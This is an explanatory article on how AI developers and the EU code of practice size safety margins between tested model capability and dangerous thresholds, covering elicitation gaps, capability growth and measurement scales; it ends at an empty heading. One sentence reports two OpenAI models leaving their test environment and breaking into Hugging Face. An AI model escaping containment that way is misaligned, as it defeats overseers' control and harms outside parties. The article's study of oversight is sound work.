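# Sizing safety margins between measured AI capability and dangerous thresholds

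## What a safety margin is and why a test score needs one

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Each company picks a level of ability that it regards as dangerous and promises stronger protections for any model that reaches it. A safety margin is a distance below that level. Once a model's test score comes within the margin, the company treats the model as if it had reached the dangerous level. Companies need a margin because test scores tend to understate a model's ability and models keep improving after the test.

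Developers make this promise in a published policy, usually called a frontier safety framework ("frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires larger developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they define and assess their thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar legislation in New York and Illinois. It also notes that the Californian law lets companies design their own risk management, so the content of a framework remains largely the developer's choice.

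### From a test result to a decision

A developer starts from a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI system to a disaster. It works out what a model would have to be able to do for that path to open, and that level of ability becomes the dangerous threshold. Then it builds tests for the ability, runs them, and compares. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the resulting rule: a risky activity such as releasing a model may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safety measures are in place. That leaves the model that is above the threshold and has no adequate protection. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's framework dealt with this case by committing the company to pause development and deployment. (Anthropic substantially rewrote the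 policy in February 2026.)

Comparing a model's test results with a danger threshold does not always give a clear answer. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an upcoming model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It based this conclusion on a few days of internal testing and on expert assessments. "Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework, and it calls for safeguards even while a model is still in development. OpenAI said that it could no longer show that Astra was below this level, not that Astra had reached it. A safety margin turns that kind of judgement into a number that the developer sets in advance.

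### What the threshold measures

Developers and regulators use the word "threshold" for limits on three different quantities: computing power, risk and capability.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anyone can apply such a limit before there is a model to test, but compute is only loosely linked to danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less compute than expected, and that a compute limit can also leave evaluators with too many large, harmless models to test. It concludes that compute is at best a first filter.

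A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk threshold would be the ideal measure for AI if anyone could estimate the risk, but AI developers have nothing comparable to aviation's decades of data on well-understood failures.

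Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are limits on what the model can do. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and far easier to test than risk. It is still a proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first decide how much risk is tolerable, then model how capability could lead to harm, and set the threshold at the capability where the risk would become intolerable. Developers would then use that threshold in daily decisions. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely the harm was.

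From here on, the dangerous threshold is always a capability threshold, and its position is taken as given. This is a limitation, because a margin for test error does not correct for a threshold that the developer put in the wrong place. A margin also needs a number to subtract from, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the main developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

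### One model between two tests

Heron is an invented model, scored on an invented scale where the dangerous threshold is 100 points. In March the developer runs a full assessment and Heron scores 85. The 15-point gap looks comfortable, so the developer releases Heron with ordinary protections. The developer completes its next full assessment and acts on the result in September.

Suppose the testers in March gave Heron a plain prompt, few tools and little time. In May, someone outside the company connects it to better software, lets it work for longer, and gets performance worth 105 points. Heron has not changed, so it was already past the threshold on the day of the test, and the test understated its capability by 20 points.

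Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could achieve with comparable effort, but says there is no clear stopping point, because there will always be another way to improve the score. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

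Now suppose the testers did their work well, and Heron's real level in March was 88. The developer keeps training it and ships updates in June and August, and by September Heron is at 104. The test was nearly right, but the decision still failed because it relied on a March score all summer. The margin has to cover the whole period until the developer has acted on the next assessment, not just until the next test begins, because a model that crosses the line in July stays under-protected until the developer has tested it and installed safeguards. The danger can also begin before a public release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

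The two errors also add up. If Heron's March score was 8 points too low and Heron then gained 9, it would be at 102 in September, although neither error alone would have put it over the threshold.

### The notation and the inequality

Five letters are enough to write this down:

- T is the dangerous threshold.
- M is the measured level, the score that the test produced.
- E is the elicitation gap, the difference between M and what the same model can do when better used.
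- G is the growth between tests, up to the moment when the developer has acted on the next one.
- B is the margin. T − B is the alert threshold, the score at which the developer must act.

(A prompting trick that someone discovers in June could go under E or G. Since it works on the unchanged model it belongs to E here, but the important thing is to count it once.)

By the end of the interval the model's real level is M + E + G, and it is past the dangerous threshold if M + E + G > T. The developer acts whenever M reaches T − B. So any model that it leaves alone has a score below T − B, and such a model can get past T only if E + G is larger than B. The developer therefore picks a small probability p that it is willing to live with, and makes B large enough that

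P(E + G > B) < p.

The left-hand side is the exceedance probability, the chance that the total error is larger than the margin. In the three versions of Heron's story, the total error, E + G, was 20, 19 and 17 points. With a margin of 20, the alert threshold would have been 80 and Heron's score of 85 would have triggered action in March in all three versions, whereas a margin of 10 would have put the threshold at 90 and the score would not have triggered action in any of them.

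*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out a structured argument that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. It applies the same idea by proposing "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" as a remedy for imperfect elicitation. The hard part is deciding how conservative the thresholds need to be, which depends on how E + G is distributed.

### How large the error can be

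Suppose a developer has ten past values of the total error X = E + G, in points: 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 11, 13, 18 and 42. The median, the middle of the list, is 9. The mean is 12, because the 42 pulls it up. The 90th percentile, the value that 90% of cases do not exceed, is 18, so a margin of 18 would have failed in one of the ten cases.

Ten values are too few to estimate a 99th percentile directly, so the developer has to assume a shape for the distribution. Three shapes matter here.

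In a normal distribution, values cluster symmetrically around the mean and large deviations are extremely rare. About 95% of values lie within two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of the mean. Human height is roughly normally distributed. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest.

A quantity is lognormally distributed if its logarithm is normally distributed. Such quantities tend to arise where many independent influences multiply. They are as likely to be above the median by a given factor as below it by the same factor, so if the median is 10 and one case in ten exceeds 20, then one case in ten also falls below 5.

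In a power law, extreme values are commoner still. City populations are the standard example: by Newman's count the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many inhabitants as the smallest town. The probability density is proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail exponent, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, stress that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually it holds only above some minimum x0. If p0 is the chance of exceeding that minimum, then for any x above it

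P(X > x) = p0·(x/x0)^−(α−1).

Take x0 = 20, p0 = 0.1 and α = 2.5. The chance of an error above 40 is 0.1 × 2^−1.5, or about 3.5%. Every further doubling of x divides the probability by the same 2.8, however far out one goes. (The exponent in this formula is α − 1, and some authors quote that number as the tail exponent, so it pays to check which one a source means.)

The three shapes in the table all have a median of 10 points and a 90th percentile of 20, so a developer with a short record could hardly tell them apart.

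| Shape of X | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Chance that X > 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23 | 28 | 34 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Lognormal | 24 | 35 | 53 | 1 in 190 |
| Power-law tail, α = 2.5 | 32 | 93 | 431 | 1 in 28 |

A developer that accepts p = 10% could set B at 20 and ignore the shape of the error distribution. At p = 1%, the margin is 28, 35 or 93 points depending on the shape assumed, and on Heron's scale a margin of 93 would mean acting on any model that scores 7 or more. So the fatness of the tail can matter more than anything the developer knows about typical errors.

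Fat tails also make the mean and standard deviation unreliable. The mean is the integral of x times its density. For a power law, that product is proportional to x^(1−α), and its integral over an unlimited range is finite only if α > 2. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, involves x² and is finite only if α > 3. Any actual sample still has an average, but if α is 2 or below, the average never settles as the sample grows, because a huge value eventually raises it again. Newman estimates α at about 1.8 for the intensity of wars and 2.3 for the populations of US cities, so war intensity has no finite mean, and city population has a finite mean but no finite variance. Most of his other estimates also fall between 2 and 3 or close to that range. If errors in AI assessments followed such a distribution, a rule such as "the mean plus two standard deviations" would have no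 stable meaning, and the developer would have to use percentiles instead.

### The margin and the safeguard

A margin is different from the safeguard it triggers, though people easily confuse the two. The margin determines when the developer acts, and the safeguard is the action: securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, blocking dangerous requests, restricting who gets access, or stopping development. Doubling B makes the developer act earlier but doesn't improve a filter that misses dangerous requests, and improving the filter doesn't make the test more accurate.

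Safeguards and safety margins affect each other in at least two ways. Safeguards that take months to install lengthen the period over which G accumulates, so a developer that has them ready in advance can manage with a smaller margin. Safeguards can also distort the measurement. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low because it refuses rather than because it lacks the ability, which is why the Google DeepMind paper calls for testing models whose capabilities no mitigation suppresses.

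A wide margin also has drawbacks. Most of the abilities in question are dual-use, so a model that could help a terrorist develop a toxin may also help a chemist develop a drug. Every extra point of B restricts some models that were never near the threshold, and much of the burden falls on their legitimate users.

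## What company frameworks and the EU code ask of the margin

Company frameworks and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI give many reasons for a safety margin but almost no figures for setting one. Anthropic published a figure for its margin in September 2023 and withdrew it thirteen months later. Google's framework includes a margin of unstated size, and OpenAI's has none by that name. The EU code requires a margin and lists the errors it must allow for, but leaves the size to the developer.

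### Anthropic's factor of six

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Anthropic's own models at ASL-2. The dangerous threshold was the start of ASL-3, which covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help.

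Anthropic worried that a training run could carry a model past the threshold before anyone noticed, because developers train models in large steps and a serious evaluation takes time and often some fine-tuning. It therefore designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a buffer of 6x in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised to test after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

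Anthropic's 6x buffer and 4x testing interval left a margin of 1.5x in the worst case. If the alert threshold is A, measured in effective compute, the dangerous threshold is 6A. A model that scores just under A passes, and its next test falls due at 4A, a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous threshold. Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could continue while the evaluators worked, but it leaves little room for the elicitation gap, the amount by which the test understates the model's capability. If the model was really as capable as one with twice its measured effective compute, it would be at 8A by the next test, well past the dangerous threshold.

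Anthropic dealt with elicitation mostly in other ways. It counted a model as ASL-3 if the model could reach the dangerous level with extra training and tooling worth less than 1% of its total training cost. In its self-replication tests, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily.

The weak point was converting the 6x buffer into a test score. For self-replication, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours, and set the alert at a 50% pass rate. It called this a conservative figure chosen to implement the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting 50% with 6x. The policy also defined the ASL-3 capability as a 50% pass rate on the same tasks, so the alert threshold and the dangerous threshold were the same on this test. Any margin came from the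 tasks being easier than surviving in the real world.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), Anthropic replaced the 6x buffer with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the threshold. According to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026), it did so because specific methods can go out of date as research moves on, and because the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough" to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

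Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes a review of its first year under the policy. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" because its techniques could not produce confident predictions. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and one round of testing had finished three days late. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

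Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the replacement in detail. A full assessment fell due when a model showed a 4x gain in effective compute on tests in the relevant fields, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted those methods in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. The assessors then had to do four things:

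- map the most likely and most serious paths to harm;
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training;
- forecast, informally, how far further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round.

Anthropic needed to conclude that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that it included headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the months after the test, and admitted that such effects were very hard to estimate.

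In terms of the inequality, Anthropic stopped fixing B and undertook to argue for each model that M + E + G would stay below T. One advantage over a fixed buffer is that poorer evidence makes this case harder to make, so the margin in effect widens when the tests are weak, while a 6x buffer stays the same however bad the test is. Anthropic foresaw that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out a risk in models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold, and that it would apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

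The drawback is that it becomes very hard to tell when the company has fallen short. Anthropic could report in 2024 that some of its tests had missed the buffer and that others were late only because the policy contained a 6x and a three-month limit. Nobody can miss "sufficiently far" in that way. The argument from immature science is also odd. If evaluators do not know how far their tests are off, that is normally a reason for a wider margin, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for not stating one. (In fairness, a buffer that no test can verify may give false comfort, and Anthropic's own record with the 6x suggests that this one partly did.)

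Version 2.2 still included one concrete margin, but in different units. A model crossed the lower of the two dangerous thresholds for AI research if it could do everything Anthropic would expect of a junior researcher working remotely. Anthropic would rule this out for any model that could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. The margin is therefore the distance between a day's programming and a junior researcher's whole job, which is large and fairly intuitive. Once a model could do those software tasks, Anthropic had to begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have the stronger security in place or nearly so by then.

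By February 2026 models had closed much of that distance. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The announcement did not estimate how far below the threshold Opus 4.6 was.

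### From a buffer to a strong argument

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to install safeguards while others carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone.

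The recommendations still start from capability thresholds. For instance, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a biological weapon, its developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic now judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and explains that judgement in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

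Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer contains a numerical buffer. Its remaining figures define the thresholds themselves. For example, the threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. These would in effect be alert thresholds, but the company has not added them. It has reworded the automated-research threshold twice since February and says the threshold has proved difficult to define, which makes it hard to set a fixed margin below it.

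Anthropic acknowledges that under the new approach, which doesn't specify tests in advance, developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties, ideally regulators, to decide which arguments are good enough.

Another fair objection is that a wide margin is of limited use if crossing it doesn't commit the developer to any particular action. The first version of Anthropic's framework required a pause if a model reached the alert threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures of their own. In April 2026 it made explicit that it remains free to pause in other cases.

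The collective action argument is not really relevant to the size of the margin, though. What competitors do may well affect how a company should respond when a model becomes dangerous, but it does not affect how far a test understates the model's capabilities or how much the model will improve by the autumn. Anthropic could have given up its unilateral commitment to pause and still published estimates of both.

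### Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's judgement

Of the current company frameworks, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to setting a margin in the sense used here. In version 3.1, published in April, Google calls the dangerous thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one, designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google calls this margin for growth between tests a "safety buffer".

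Google gives neither a size nor a unit for the buffer. An alert threshold may draw on test results, expert assessments and other sources of information, so it need not be a score. If the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, Google "may" test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. This is the right idea, since faster progress calls for a shorter interval between tests or a larger margin, but the wording does not oblige Google to do either.

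Sizing a buffer to last until the next assessment requires an estimate of when that will be, and Google has no fixed timetable. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. It fully assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and Google believes the gain could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. Smaller checks on intermediate versions help it decide. If Google compared each update only with the previous one, two updates worth four points each on Heron's scale might both look too small for a full assessment, although together they would use up eight points of margin. Its framework specifies a comparison with the last fully assessed version, which is safer.

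Google addresses the elicitation gap mainly by trying to test its models with the tools and computing time that real users are likely to give them. It accepts that its evaluations have to be conservative because outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do. The exception is AI research, where Google does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up the work with its models. It in effect assumes that E is small there, so it may judge that capability partly from its own progress. The assumption is plausible as long as Google's researchers make full use of the newest model before the assessment.

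Google's April update also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the critical ones. A tracked level marks the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm, and it has its own safeguards. Tracked levels differ from alert thresholds, which don't correspond to any harm of their own and exist only because the measurement may be wrong or out of date.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no numerical buffer below its two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and its August 2026 decision on Astra depended on what it could no longer rule out. Anthropic's approach in version 2.2 similarly counts doubt against the model. But outsiders can predict little from such a rule, because the outcome depends on how much doubt the company tolerates before it says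 that it cannot rule something out.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's chapter on safety and security as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

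Measure 4.1 of the code contains the margin. A signatory must first divide each of the main systemic risks into tiers. The tiers have to be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached, so there is always a next line to keep away from. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must build a safety margin into that decision. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and to take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

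- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment;
- limits of the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the historical accuracy of similar assessments;
- limits of the safeguards, which people or models may circumvent, disable or subvert.

Capability gains after the assessment are G, and under-elicitation is E. Safeguard failure has no term in the inequality, because the code's margin applies to risk as a whole and B applies only to capability. If a model is still below the dangerous threshold and has only ordinary protections, the developer's case depends on E and G. If the model is already above the threshold, the case depends on the safeguards, and the margin mainly has to cover their possible failure. A developer that reports one margin for both situations has probably not thought through this difference.

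The phrase about historical accuracy is the most demanding part of the measure, and company frameworks have nothing quite like it. Google's framework, for instance, lists later capability improvements and the circumvention of safeguards among the factors its risk assessments may consider, in wording close to the code's, but it doesn't list the accuracy of past assessments. To account for past accuracy, a developer has to compare old assessments with what the models later turned out to be capable of, and use the differences to inform the margin. The code helps a little by requiring signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

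The code does not specify the size of the margin. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, by best practice or something better, and since the code also accepts purely qualitative estimates of risk, a signatory could probably describe its margin in words. METR's (2025) model outline for company frameworks, based largely on the code, also calls for "appropriate safety margins". A company that wanted to do the minimum could write a paragraph acknowledging each kind of uncertainty and then act only when measured capability reached the threshold. It would be hard to defend that margin as appropriate, but a regulator would have to challenge it without a required number to cite.

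Other parts of the code limit how much the margin has to cover. Under Measure 4.2, signatories must act on risks that are already unacceptable or that they can reasonably foresee becoming so soon. They must also update their assessment of their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the case for its safety, they must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change.

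That last rule would have blocked any summer update to Heron that brought a material gain until the developer had reassessed the model. It would not have helped in May, when an outsider connected the unchanged model to better software. The developer must update its assessment only within a reasonable time of learning about such a change. So for a signatory that follows the code, the margin matters most for improvements that the developer neither makes nor controls.

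### Who checks the margin

| Rule | Size of the margin | When the next assessment is due | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | 6x effective compute | Every 4x effective compute and every 3 months | The company, which reports the results to its board and trust |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | "Sufficiently" below the threshold | After 4x effective compute or 6 months of accumulated improvements | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
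| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None stated | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, and after significant jumps | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in most cases |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | A "safety buffer" of unstated size | Before a new frontier model's first external release, then after material gains | Internal governance bodies |
| EU code (2025) | "Appropriate" | Before release, then usually every 6 months for the most capable models | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

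In every row, the developer decides whether its own margin is wide enough. Anthropic has added the most outside scrutiny. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report whenever the Trust asks, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and its public version omits important information. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right, so a test that greatly understated a model's capability could still pass this check.

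The EU code goes further, because signatories must show their reasoning to a public authority. Under Measure 7.2, the report on each model must justify why its risks are acceptable, detail the safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Other measures require the developer to describe how it elicited the model's abilities and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. An official could use the report to make rough estimates of E and G and compare them with the stated margin. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them.

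The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it may show compliance by other appropriate methods, which need not include a margin under Measure 4.1.

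Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a numerical buffer, but by signing the EU code, both companies agreed to apply a safety margin and report its details to the AI Office. Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address regulatory requirements that go beyond its policy, so the policy is an incomplete guide to the margin Anthropic applies.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93, and impose fines under Article 101, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

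The AI Office's power to evaluate models matters most for the margin. If the Office tested a model with better elicitation than the developer had used, the difference between the two scores would directly measure part of E. Doing this regularly would take a lot of skilled people, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the Office's evaluation unit at 36. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Until it does more of its own testing, it will depend largely on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (高).

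The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories must publish a summary of a model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results, but not necessarily the size of the margin. Anthropic's Risk Reports must give the company's view on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not its distance from one. Independent graders such as the Future of Life Institute also lack this information, and they cannot rate a margin where a framework has no quantitative threshold.

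Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a safety margin. A company could satisfy SB 53 with a framework that triggers safeguards exactly at the dangerous level.

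## Choosing the scale on which to measure the distance

A safety margin needs a unit. Heron's margin was in points on an invented scale, and Anthropic's first one was in effective compute. A developer could also state its margin as a task length, a number of months or an amount of risk.

To decide whether a model has passed a threshold, a developer only needs a scale that puts models in the right order. To size a margin, the developer also needs a step of a given size to mean roughly the same gain at different points on the scale. This is because the developer estimates the usual size of E and G from past models, which were lower on the scale, and then applies those figures just below T. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Strictly speaking, that is probably right, but the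 measures fail in different ways, and some of the failures are manageable.

### Test scores

The simplest unit is the share of test tasks that a model solves. Its great advantage is that evaluators can build the test around the danger itself, such as the steps of a cyberattack. But a score cannot go above 100%, so further gains hardly show once a model is near the top.

The meaning of a percentage point also depends on where the score falls on the scale. Statisticians often correct for this by using log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of tasks solved. In log-odds, the scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are about one unit apart. An elicitation gap of 4 points on an easy test, from 85% to 89%, would be about 9 points on a harder test where the same model scores 45%. A developer that measured the gap on the easy test and used a 4-point margin on the harder one would have less than half the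 margin it needed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of curve to put many tests on one scale, estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty together. The index has no ceiling as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. However, the assumed shape of the curve determines which steps on the scale count as equal, and Lewis points out that other shapes can fit the data just as well. A general index may also barely change when one dangerous skill improves sharply.

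### Effective compute

To measure effective compute, a developer trains a series of models with the same recipe but increasing amounts of computing power, then plots their performance on relevant tasks against the compute used. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement equal to scaling up the baseline model's training compute K times. It planned to track this on data such as code and science during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and it called the measurement an open research question.

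The same fourfold increase in inputs can bring different gains in a particular skill. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in one of Anthropic's internal coding tests, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic still judged the improvement to be below its 4x trigger for full testing.

A deeper problem with the curve is that the size of an efficiency gain depends on the scale at which one measures it and the recipe one starts from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They report that progress can look exponential or nonexistent, depending on the baseline.

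They also found that several improvements together gave a 7.9x gain, where multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. For someone setting a margin, these two findings pull in opposite directions. Multiplying separate gains overstates growth, which errs on the safe side, while measuring a gain in small experiments can understate what it is worth in a frontier model, which doesn't. (Gundlach and colleagues' own models had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so their figures for large models are extrapolations.)

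Much of the gain in AI capability now comes after pretraining. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to an article by writers from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. They say pretraining compute is a steadily weaker guide to capability now that developers rely on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A developer that measures the distance in effective compute therefore has to estimate the gains from those methods separately.

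### Task length

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

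Equal multiples of task length are only roughly equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, each doubling adds about the same difficulty, which supports measuring in multiples of task length, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this continues beyond the longest tasks, which take about 30 hours.

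The measurements are also very noisy. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is more than four times the estimate, so measurement error alone could use up a 4x margin. For Opus 4.6, the newsletter Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. METR warned that measurements over 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It added far longer tasks in November 2026, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

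METR's tasks are mostly software, and it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen, so a software horizon is weak evidence of the distance to a biological threshold. The horizons are also measured at a 50% success rate. A hacker who can retry without penalty may need a much lower rate, while someone following a long laboratory protocol may need a much higher one at every step. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

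### Months and risk

Calendar time is easy to measure, and developers already plan in it. If safeguards take three months to install, a two-month margin is too small. But equal periods bring equal gains only while progress is steady, and a date doesn't measure how capable a model is, so a developer still needs another scale for M and T. It is best to calculate the margin on that scale and then convert it to months.

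If the distance were measured in estimated risk, equal steps would mean equal increases in expected harm, and a developer could compare its margins for biology and hacking. But risk is as hard to estimate for a margin as for a threshold, and the error in the estimate could easily be larger than E and G combined. Risk may also rise in jumps. If an attacker lacks five skills, a model that supplies four may add little danger until a later version supplies the fifth.

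### Why ratios and logarithms help

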